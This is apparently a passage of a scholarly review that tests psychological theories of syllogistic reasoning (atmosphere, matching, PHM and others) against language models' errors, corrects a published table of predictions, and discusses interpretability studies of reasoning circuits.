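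Worked examples changed which errors LLaMA made but barely changed its accuracy. Even when all five examples came from the same invalid premise pair and had the answer "nothing follows", the model got 366 of 370 problems wrong. But the share of errors that atmosphere theory predicts fell from 83% to 48%. For example, given the premises "all siameses are felines; all cats are felines", the model answered "some cats are siameses", whereas atmosphere theory predicts a conclusion with "all".

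Fine-tuned Pythia has the highest coverage in the table, at 97% of errors on invalid pairs, but this figure is misleading because 70% of the model's answers combined "nothing follows" with another conclusion. The model had apparently learned the right answer to invalid pairs but often added a conclusion in the atmosphere mood. Atmosphere describes those additions well, but the model's first answer was usually correct.

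Belief bias may also have contributed to LLaMA's step-by-step result. Given "all chickadees are winged animals; all birds are winged animals", it concluded that all chickadees are birds, all birds are chickadees and some birds are chickadees. Atmosphere predicts the two "all" conclusions. But it is true that all chickadees are birds and that some birds are chickadees, so the model could have produced those conclusions from learned facts about birds. Repeating the analysis with unrelated nouns would show how much of the 83% comes from the moods alone.

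### Errors in the table of predictions

Bertolazzi and colleagues also scored matching, conversion and the probability heuristics model (PHM). They concluded that only atmosphere had high coverage of LLaMA-3 8B's errors on invalid pairs, its errors on valid pairs and its correct answers. That comparison depends on their table of predictions, which they adapted from Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's 2012 list. Many of the table's entries are wrong.

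Swapping the premises is an easy way to find the mistakes. AE3 is "all artists are bakers; no chemists are bakers", and EA3 is "no artists are bakers; all chemists are bakers". These are the same problem with artists and chemists exchanged, so if PHM predicts Eca for AE3, it must predict Eac for EA3, but the table lists Eca for both.

| Theory | Entries that break the theory's rule | Valid conclusions named, as reported | Valid conclusions named, by the rule |
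|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | 0 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Matching | 10 | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| Conversion | 16 | 33.3% | 62.5% |
| PHM | 14 | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The matching errors are E conclusions ("No A are C") for pairs without an E premise, and the conversion errors are "no valid conclusion" (NVC) answers for pairs whose twins have a conclusion.

The 14 PHM errors are IE1, IE2, IE3, EI2, EI4, EA3, EA4, OA3, OA4, OE1 and the four OI pairs. In most of them, one or both conclusions have their terms in the wrong order. For IE1, "some artists are bakers; no bakers are chemists", the second conclusion should attach to the premise that begins with "some artists". That gives Oac, the only valid conclusion, but the table has Oca. The count leaves out pairs whose premises share a mood, some of which also have problems. For AA1, the table allows both term orders, although the attachment rule allows only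 one.

The reported PHM score doesn't match the printed table either. The printed entries include 26 of the 48 valid conclusions, or 54%, while the reported 60.4% corresponds to 29. The scoring may therefore have used different predictions from those in the paper. Under the full attachment rule, PHM predicts 32 valid conclusions, two more than atmosphere theory.

The paper has a few other inconsistent numbers, which matter less. The accuracies on invalid pairs appear to come from dividing by 360 problems instead of 370, which raises them by less than one percentage point. The paper gives the correlation between LLaMA-3 8B's and people's accuracy on each valid pair as 0.48 in one place and 0.74 in another.

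### How the theories rank after corrections

The entries for atmosphere theory are all correct, so its coverage figures are too. Its lead over the other theories is less certain, and each comparison depends on different premise pairs.

**Conversion** makes the same predictions as atmosphere on all 27 valid pairs once the table is corrected, so it has the same coverage there, including 63% of LLaMA-3 8B's step-by-step errors and 92% of its correct answers. It does far worse on invalid pairs because it predicts NVC for 28 of the 37, and LLaMA-3 8B almost never answered NVC. If the errors were spread evenly over the invalid pairs, conversion could cover at most 24% of the errors, compared with atmosphere's 83%.

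The correction also removes one of the paper's findings. Bertolazzi and colleagues report that conversion predicted 58% (28 of 48) of the fine-tuned LLaMA's errors on valid pairs. Atmosphere predicted six. The conversion and atmosphere columns differ on these pairs only where the conversion column wrongly has NVC, so at least 22 of the 48 errors must have been NVC answers. With the right entries, conversion predicts the same six errors as atmosphere. For fine-tuned Pythia, the share of errors that conversion predicts falls from 51% to 18%.

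The fine-tuned LLaMA often answered that nothing follows when a conclusion did follow. Both mReasoner and PHM can produce this error, but a list of PHM's predicted conclusions leaves out the part of the theory that produces it.

**Matching** can't be ranked against atmosphere on the invalid pairs without the individual answers. The ten wrong entries in the printed table put matching at a serious disadvantage. A model that always answered in the atmosphere mood would agree with matching on 51% of invalid pairs according to the table, but on 78% according to the matching rule. Applied correctly, matching could cover from about 61% to 95% of LLaMA-3 8B's errors on the invalid pairs, assuming each pair has the same number of errors. The range is wide because the two theories differ only on the eight pairs that combine an E and an O premise.

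The valid pairs provide some evidence against matching. LLaMA-3 8B gave 168 correct conclusions in the mood that atmosphere predicts, and it gave about one conclusion per problem. Matching predicts a valid conclusion for only 14 of the pairs, or 140 problems. At least 28 of the correct conclusions must therefore have been O conclusions from an E and an I premise, where matching predicts E. But a logical reasoner would also give these answers, so they don't favour atmosphere over logic.

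PHM remains a serious competitor to atmosphere because, on every invalid pair, its first answer has the mood that atmosphere predicts. The 83% therefore supports both theories' choice of mood equally, and only the order of the terms and the frequency of PHM's second answers could distinguish them. A fixed list of answers also puts PHM at a disadvantage, as Bischofberger and Ragni found with human data.

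For LLaMA-3 8B without examples or fine-tuning, the evidence supports a rule that derives the mood of the conclusion from the moods of the premises, usually without checking whether any conclusion follows. Atmosphere is the simplest such rule, but the published figures don't rule out PHM.

### PaLM 2 and Llama 2 compared with people

Eisape and colleagues found that the response distributions of all four sizes of PaLM 2 correlated fairly strongly with the human ones. The correlation was highest for PaLM 2 Small, the second-largest model, which was also more accurate than people. A perfect reasoner that chose at random among the valid conclusions correlated relatively weakly with the human responses, so the models must have shared some of people's errors.

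To look for those errors, the researchers plotted each valid pair's accuracy against the entropy of the answers, fitted a straight line and calculated

residual = actual accuracy − accuracy predicted from the entropy.

A large negative residual means a reasoner is confident and wrong, as most people are on EA1. The three pairs with the most extreme human residuals were also outliers for PaLM 2. Across all 27 valid pairs, the correlation between human and model residuals was higher for the larger models.

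This is good evidence that people and PaLM 2 are overconfident on some of the same pairs. However, two reasoners could have the same residual on a pair and favour different wrong conclusions. The low sampling temperature may also have made the models' answers look more uniform than people's. Comparing the most common wrong answer on each pair would be a more direct test.

Even the same wrong answer may not identify a theory, since the usual error on EA1, "no artists are chemists", fits atmosphere, matching, conversion and PHM. IE4, "some bakers are artists; no bakers are chemists", is more useful because atmosphere and matching predict different answers to it. Atmosphere predicts a conclusion in mood O, which is the mood of the valid answer, while matching predicts mood E. Both predict mood E for EA1, which is wrong. People do little better than chance on IE4, while PaLM 2 Small and Large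 were much more accurate. Atmosphere would predict this success on IE4 along with poor performance on EA1, but logic also predicts success on IE4, and two pairs are too few to settle the question.

Llama 2's answers correlated substantially less with human answers than PaLM 2's did, and its residuals became slightly less human-like as model size increased. None of the four theories easily explains its trouble with IA1, since all four predict a valid answer there. Together, the PaLM 2 and Llama 2 results don't support a general claim that larger models make more human-like errors on syllogisms.

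### A different theory on other problems

Evidence for that claim also extends beyond syllogisms. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* tested the erotetic theory, according to which people treat premises as raising a question with several possible answers. When they get new information, they keep the answer that fits it best and drop the others, sometimes too early.

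Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. Nothing follows about Mary, because John could have the queen and someone else the jack while Sally has a king. Yet in earlier experiments, 60% of people accepted that Mary has an ace. Sally's king matches the first possibility, so they forget the second.

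The researchers used a program that implements the theory to generate 400 problems on which it predicts a fallacy, and discarded 17 on which it turned out not to predict one. They phrased the other 383 as stories about subjects such as alchemy, gave them to 38 models, and asked what, if anything, followed.

Models with higher Chatbot Arena ratings tended to have a larger share of errors that were predicted fallacies (rank correlation 0.36, *p* = 0.03). This share also rose with estimated training compute among the 19 models with an estimate (rank correlation 0.49). Accuracy had no relation to the ratings. Average accuracy was 41%, with a range from 19% to 92%.

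The rank correlation of 0.36 between ratings and predicted fallacies is modest, accounting for about 13% of the variation in ranks. Many of the 38 models come from the same few companies, so they aren't fully independent observations.

The study also didn't compare the erotetic theory with a rival or with random errors. The generator kept only problems for which the predicted fallacy is a single definite statement, without an "or". Stronger models may be more likely to give short, definite answers, and some of those would match the prediction by chance. Researchers could test this explanation by scoring the same answers against conclusions that have the same form but that the theory doesn't predict.

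### Where recent models make too few errors

The models with the highest accuracies on the full nine-option task in these studies are now old. Without fine-tuning, the best accuracy Bertolazzi and colleagues report over all 64 pairs is 50%, for the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3 8B. Fine-tuning the base version raised its accuracy to 96%, where an answer counted as correct if it included at least one correct conclusion.

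More recent evidence comes from an easier task, the one-word verdicts that Poddar and colleagues collected from 14 models. Each model gave 1,920 verdicts, on 160 syllogisms with four kinds of prompt and three temperatures. Multiplying by the error rates gives the approximate number of errors available for a fit:

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Valid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 8 | 99.1% |
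| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 10 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 13 | 98.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0% | 19 | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 96.0% | 77 | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 81 | 91.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 607 | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 685 | 50.7% |

The top four models accepted no invalid arguments, so their few errors were all rejections of valid ones. This is strong evidence against the theory that atmosphere describes these models, because a reasoner who followed it would accept invalid conclusions whose mood fits the premises. One such argument in the test set is "all things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore, cars have engines".

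If such a model had the same error rate on the nine-option task as Gemini 2.5 Flash had here, researchers would need more than 20,000 answers to collect 86 errors, the number LLaMA-3 8B made in 270 problems. Those errors might also come from only a few premise pairs. The nine-option task is harder, so researchers could need fewer answers, but newer models may make even fewer mistakes.

Weaker models still make hundreds of errors, though these are only binary verdicts. Poddar and colleagues attribute part of the errors to belief bias, the tendency to accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones. Twelve of the 14 models did better when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted, and the average gap across all 14 was 11 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B had a gap of 47 points, with 82% correct when they agreed and 35% when they conflicted.

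Much of that gap may have nothing to do with belief. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 problems where logic and believability agree are invalid, while 58 of the 78 where they conflict are valid. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many arguments, and its gap was −14 points. A fairer measure would compare believable with unbelievable conclusions separately for valid and invalid arguments.

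### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies fits all the main theories to the same model's answers. Eisape and colleagues used only mReasoner. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared four theories on two models, but they left out mReasoner and scored lists of answers instead of probabilities. Several specific comparisons would therefore add a great deal:

- atmosphere, matching, conversion, PHM and mReasoner on one model's answers to all 64 pairs, with NVC included and some pairs held out
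- atmosphere against PHM on the order of the terms in LLaMA-3 8B's answers
- the erotetic theory against mental-model theory on the same language-model answers
- any of these theories on the nine-option answers of a recent model that reasons at length.

The comparison between atmosphere and PHM would be the easiest to run, because LLaMA-3 8B is an open model and the original test needed only 640 problems. Repeating the test with unrelated nouns and a corrected table of predictions would also show whether atmosphere's 83% coverage depends on familiar content.

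## Whether a good fit reveals the mechanism

Atmosphere theory predicts most of LLaMA-3 8B's step-by-step errors, and from this Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that language models use the quantifiers in the premises as cues. They also acknowledge that their evidence is mainly behavioural, and that a fuller analysis would connect it to causes inside the model. Getting from "the theory predicts the answers" to "the model works that way" takes four claims:

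1. The theory predicts the answers, although it could easily have failed to.
2. No other plausible process predicts them as well.
3. The theory still predicts the answers when the problems or the prompt change.
4. Parts of the model carry out the steps that the theory describes.

A fit to the 64 premise pairs supports the first claim at best. The others need different evidence.

### Why different processes can give the same table

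Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), argue that close fits often give theories with free parameters undeserved credibility. A reader also needs to know how flexible the theory is, how much the data vary, and how likely other outcomes were.

A theory is more flexible the fewer results it rules out. Atmosphere with a guessing rate and an NVC rate cannot make Eac more common than Oac on EI1 at any values of the two rates. A score on mReasoner's first component rules out much less, because any set of answers gets a score. The more variable the data are, the less firmly they exclude the results that a theory can't fit. With 30 answers to a pair, sampling error can make a wrong prediction look acceptable.

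LLaMA-3 8B's fit to atmosphere theory is some evidence for the theory because the model could plausibly have contradicted it. Pythia-1.4B's errors matched the theory no better than chance, and a logical model would have answered NVC to 37 premise pairs. For theories with more parameters, researchers can test whether other results would have fit worse by shuffling the 64 response distributions among the premise pairs and fitting the theory again. If the shuffled data fit nearly as well, the original fit is little evidence for the theory.

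Roberts and Pashler knew of no lasting theory whose initial support came from good fits alone. Their critics, Rodgers and Rowe, offered six examples. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answer that the three from outside psychology, including Kepler's, were good practice because it was easy to see which data would have contradicted the theory. They consider the three from psychology flawed.

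Even a fit that passes these checks can leave several processes standing. Consider three programs:

- One combines the signs of the two premises, as atmosphere theory describes, and picks the term order from the figure.
- One looks up the mood and term order in a memorised list.
- One is mReasoner with its search probability set to zero, which builds a small model of the premises before it applies the same rules for mood and term order.

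All three give almost the same answers to the 64 pairs. In statistical terms, the data don't identify the process. Collecting more answers to the same pairs doesn't help, because the expected response distributions are nearly equal.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows which answers do help. An answer multiplies the odds of one theory against another by

P(answer | first theory) / P(answer | second theory).

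An E conclusion to EA1 does not change the odds between the atmosphere and matching theories if both give it a probability of 0.9. But if atmosphere gives an O conclusion to EI1 a probability of 0.9 and matching gives it 0.1, one such answer multiplies the odds in favour of atmosphere by nine.

### Three explanations of an atmosphere-like pattern

If a language model's conclusions usually have the mood that atmosphere predicts, the model may be following a rule about quantifiers and ignoring the nouns. Copying a quantifier from one of the premises is one such rule, but it can't produce an O conclusion from EI1, because "some … are not" appears in neither premise. To get O, the model has to combine the "no" of one premise with the "some" of the other.

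Another explanation is imitation. Eisape and colleagues suggest that PaLM 2 reproduces biases of the people who wrote its training text. If so, a model's answers should match people's even where those differ from atmosphere's predictions. It should often answer NVC to EE3, as 76% of people do, and Eac to EI1. LLaMA-3 8B almost never answers NVC, so it fails that part of the test badly. It may still imitate ordinary writing rather than people's answers in experiments, since written arguments rarely end with "nothing follows". Researchers could count how often such endings occur in published training text.

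The pattern might also come from the probability of the sentences themselves. A model may favour "no artists are chemists" over "some chemists are not artists" because it is a likelier sentence, whatever the premises are. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the mood that atmosphere predicts depends on the premises. But it could raise the fit on premise pairs where the likelier sentence happens to have the predicted mood.

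| Change to the problem | Quantifier rule | Imitation of people | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the premises | No preferred mood | No clear prediction | Preference remains |
| Use EI1 | O if the model combines quantifiers, E or I if it copies | Mostly Eac | Same favourite as for other pairs |
| Change the nouns | Mood stays the same | Mood mostly stays the same | Conclusions shift towards likelier sentences |
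| Replace "no" with a new word that the prompt defines | Pattern remains if the rule uses meaning | Pattern weakens | Conclusions shift towards familiar wording |

The best evidence on the role of probability comes from other kinds of argument. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (Wang and Shi, 2025) tested ten open models on arguments with "or" and "if". For example, given "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book" and "Jane isn't watching a show", can we infer that John is reading a book? Combining 24 logical forms with 1,000 sets of sentences gave 24,000 questions. Some forms added "must" or "may" to the statements.

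They measured how surprising each prompt was by its perplexity,

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i*. On valid arguments, the models did slightly better with less surprising prompts, but the correlation was only −0.09. A regression on perplexity, the form of the argument and the presence of "must" or "may" explained 34% of the variance, or 54% when it also allowed for differences between the models. Each of the three factors improved the fit significantly. When Wang and Shi replaced the content with nonsense words, perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, but the differences between the logical forms largely remained.

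This is good evidence that the probability of the prompt predicts performance poorly. It doesn't rule out the sentence-probability explanation of atmosphere, because that explanation concerns the conclusion rather than the prompt, and the models in this experiment only answered yes or no.

An effect of logical form also doesn't mean that a model uses logic. "A or B; not B; therefore A" is equivalent to "if not A, then B; not B; therefore A". Yet Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B gave the correct answer an average probability of 96% on the valid "or" arguments and 2% on this kind of "if" argument. The gap was much smaller in the 710 responses that Wang and Shi collected from people, with 69% and 63% correct. Mixtral's "logical form" effect is therefore partly a response to wording, as a rule about quantifier words would be.

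### How averaging can hide fixed habits

Researchers usually pool a model's answers over many word triples. Suppose a language model always answers II1 with "some … are …" for 20 of 30 triples and with NVC for the other ten. The pooled distribution is 67% Iac and 33% NVC, close to the human figures of 61% and 33%. mReasoner can fit this distribution by finding a counterexample in a third of its runs. But the language model never varies its answer for a given triple, so a search that succeeds one time in three wrongly describes how it responds.

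A mixture of habits can also produce the answers predicted by a theory that the language model doesn't follow. On EI1, a language model might answer Eac for some triples by copying the word "no", and Oca for others by reasoning correctly. The probability heuristics model (PHM) predicts these as the first and second answers, but the language model doesn't use PHM's procedure on either set of triples.

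Repeated samples can reveal the difference. Let *a* be the probability that two samples for the same triple agree, and *b* the probability that two samples for different triples agree. Then

(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

is 1 if each triple has its own fixed answer and 0 if the model draws from the same distribution for every triple. In the II1 example, *b* is 0.54. With fixed habits *a* is 1, and for a single probabilistic reasoner *a* would be about the same as *b*.

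This calculation requires the individual samples. If researchers keep only the most frequent answer for each triple, as Eisape and colleagues appear to have done, *a* is always 1. A low sampling temperature also raises *a*. Researchers should therefore sample from the model's unmodified probabilities, and theories should fit the answers to individual triples as well as the pooled answers.

### The case for inference from behaviour

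Behaviour can still be strong evidence. Psychologists can't inspect the steps of their participants' reasoning either, but they have ruled out theories from answers alone. For example, a rule that uses only moods can't explain why accuracy depends on the figure. Outside researchers often have only the answers when they study proprietary models. Some claims about mechanism concern only how answers depend on problems. The claim that the mood of the conclusion depends on the quantifiers and not on the nouns, for instance, can be true whichever parts of the model are responsible.

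A theory is more credible when it predicts answers to problems that were not used to fit it. PHM's success with "most" and "few" in human experiments is an example. Longer arguments provide a similar test. Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced an "all" premise with a chain of two or three "all" premises, using nonsense words. Atmosphere theory assigns an "all" premise a plus on both features, so adding more "all" premises never changes the predicted mood.

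| LLaMA-3 8B's accuracy | 2 premises | 3 premises | 4 premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 45% | 40% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned | 99% | 94% | 85% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues see the fine-tuned model's decline as a sign that it may have learned a sophisticated form of pattern matching instead of the rules of inference. The decline in the step-by-step setting doesn't refute the atmosphere theory, because a model can get the mood of a conclusion right and its terms wrong. Comparing the moods of the fine-tuned model's conclusions across the three lengths would show whether this happened.

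A theory can also predict the effect of a changed prompt. Suppose researchers ask a model to look for a situation in which the premises are true and its conclusion is false. mReasoner's search probability should rise while its other three parameters stay the same. If searches on II1 succeed 90% of the time and the search probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, NVC responses should rise from 18% to 54%. Answers to IA1 should hardly change, because its usual conclusion has no counterexample. If NVC responses rise equally on both pairs, the instruction has only made the model more reluctant to draw conclusions.

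### Tests that change the words

The most efficient edits change one word and make the theories disagree. EI1 and EA1 differ only in whether the second premise says "some bakers are chemists" or "all bakers are chemists":

| Prediction | EI1 | EA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | O | E |
| Matching | E | E |
| PHM, first answer | E | E |
| Logic | O | O |

Only atmosphere theory predicts that changing "some" to "all" will switch the mood. Testing both versions with the same nouns also removes most of the influence of particular words.

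A model's consistency across versions of a syllogism is informative only alongside its accuracy. Poddar and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the same verdict on all four versions of a syllogism, with normal or nonsense words and the premises in either order. A high score could mean that the model responds to logical form, but a model that rejected every argument would also score 100%.

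Invented quantifiers would show whether a model follows a rule about meaning or a habit tied to familiar words. A prompt could define "blick artists are bakers" to mean that no artist is a baker, and then use "blick" in the premises and answer options. Before the syllogisms, the model should answer simple questions to show that it understands the definition. In a control version that leaves "blick" undefined, a model that only copies quantifiers could still answer "blick artists are chemists", although nobody could know whether this follows.

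Premises with "most" need a similar control. Given "most artists are bakers; all bakers are chemists", a model that repeats the first quantifier gives the "most" conclusion that PHM predicts. If the premises are swapped, PHM still predicts "most", but the copying model switches to "all".

When a model reasons in writing, researchers can compare its reasoning with its answer. If it answers NVC because it has found a counterexample, the written reasoning should usually describe one. But a described counterexample may have had no effect on the answer. A better test is to remove or insert a counterexample before the model gives its final answer, and see whether the answer changes. The two-step prompt that Bertolazzi and colleagues used makes this easy, because the model writes its reasoning and its final answer separately.

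### A circuit for completing a syllogism

Researchers can test the fourth claim directly by intervening inside a model. Anthony did this with ablations, but on small networks he had trained on human answers. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the components a language model uses to complete a syllogism. They mainly studied GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters and 384 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

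The basic problem was AA1 with letters: "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Kim and colleagues compared the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two possible last words:

logit(C) − logit(B).

A positive difference counts as success. There were 90 problems with letters, 90 with words and true premises, and 90 with words and false premises.

To find the relevant heads, they used activation patching:

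1. Run the model on the original problem and record its internal activations.
2. Replace the second B with a new letter, as in "All D are C", which breaks the link between the premises.
3. Run the model on the broken problem, but give one component the activations it had in the original run.
4. Measure how far the preference for C returns.

The results suggest a process with four stages. Some heads first raise the score of B, because "A are" was followed by B in the first premise. Four heads in earlier layers detect that B occurs in both premises. Another head uses this information to lower the score of B. Later heads then carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the prediction.

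Kim and colleagues then tested the full circuit of heads by replacing head outputs with their averages. On the letter problems, removing the circuit's heads reduced the preference for C, and keeping only those heads fully restored it. On problems with words and false premises, the circuit was necessary but not sufficient. Changing the first noun (A), which is irrelevant to the choice between B and C, lowered the logit difference by 0.66 on average in problems with words and by 0.00 in problems with letters. Other heads, which carry knowledge about the words, seem to interfere.

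The model reached at least 60% accuracy on four of the 15 valid forms of syllogism, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama 3.2 1B suppressed the middle term in a similar way. Two Qwen2.5 models suppressed it at a different position in the text, and the two smallest Pythia models showed no stable pattern.

The circuit provides little evidence about atmosphere, matching or PHM. Those theories predict the conclusion's mood and term order, but the prompt already contains its quantifier and subject, so the model only had to choose the last word. The model suppresses a first answer, a little like mReasoner correcting its first conclusion, but it doesn't need a counterexample. The suppressed answer, "All A are B", is valid, since it repeats a premise.

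The closest match is the substitution strategy that some people describe when they think aloud, in which they copy "all A are B" and replace B with C. The accuracy figures fit this reading. In the premise order that Kim and colleagues list, accuracy averages 29% over the eight forms whose first premise has A as its subject, and 53% over the seven whose first premise has A as its predicate. In the first group, the text contains an "A are …" sentence that biases the model towards B.

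Four of the forms are the IE pairs, for which "some A are not C" is always the valid conclusion:

| Pair | Premises | GPT-2 Medium prefers C to B | People give the valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE1 | some A are B; no B are C | 18% | 44% |
| IE2 | some B are A; no C are B | 53% | 13% |
| IE3 | some A are B; no C are B | 9% | 20% |
| IE4 | some B are A; no B are C | 53% | 28% |

People do best on IE1 and worst on IE2. GPT-2 does far better on IE2 than on IE1, although its 53% there is only about chance on a choice between two words. The tasks are too different to compare the percentages directly, but the figural effect found in people doesn't explain why these problems are hard for GPT-2.

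### Shared mechanisms in everyday reasoning

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) makes the stronger claim that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching when they reason about everyday causes. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible completions. For example, if the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, does the soup get warmer or colder?

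People were right 71% of the time, and irrelevant details had large effects. In one set of scenarios, 79% correctly chose "colder" for coffee on the table, but fewer than 1% did so for stew. Google's Gemma 4 12B did poorly on the same kinds of problem as people, and its results correlated with theirs at 0.89 across 22 combinations of topic and question format.

Studdiford and Lupyan then classified the attention heads in 15 of the models. They changed either a detail that affects the right answer, such as "North" to "South", or one that doesn't, such as "painting" to "mountain". Patching showed which heads responded more to the first kind of change (abstraction-sensitive heads) and which responded more to the second (content-sensitive heads). Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the models' similarity to people more than switching off abstraction-sensitive or random heads did.

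For the models, this is better evidence than a good fit, because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause. However, in Gemma the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, and the researchers did not match the random heads to them by layer. Damage to early layers can disrupt all later layers. Removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than removing the random heads did, so part of the lost similarity may reflect general damage.

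The evidence for people is weaker. Studdiford and Lupyan didn't intervene on human reasoning, so the claim that people and language models share a mechanism still depends on the similarity of their answers. Consistent errors on a second attempt make random guessing unlikely, but they don't identify the process that produced the answers. Studdiford and Lupyan say that their results don't rule out abstract world models in either people or language models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate but resembled people less, and the study didn't examine their internal mechanisms.

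Their scenarios depend on world knowledge, whereas theories of the syllogism start from quantifiers and term order, so the results don't favour any of those theories. But the method would transfer well to syllogisms. Researchers could record a model's activations at the quantifier of the second premise in EA1 and patch them into a run on EI1. If the model combines quantifiers as atmosphere theory describes, its conclusion should change from "some … are not" to "no", with the same nouns. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Studdiford and Lupyan tested how a model chooses the quantifier of its conclusion.
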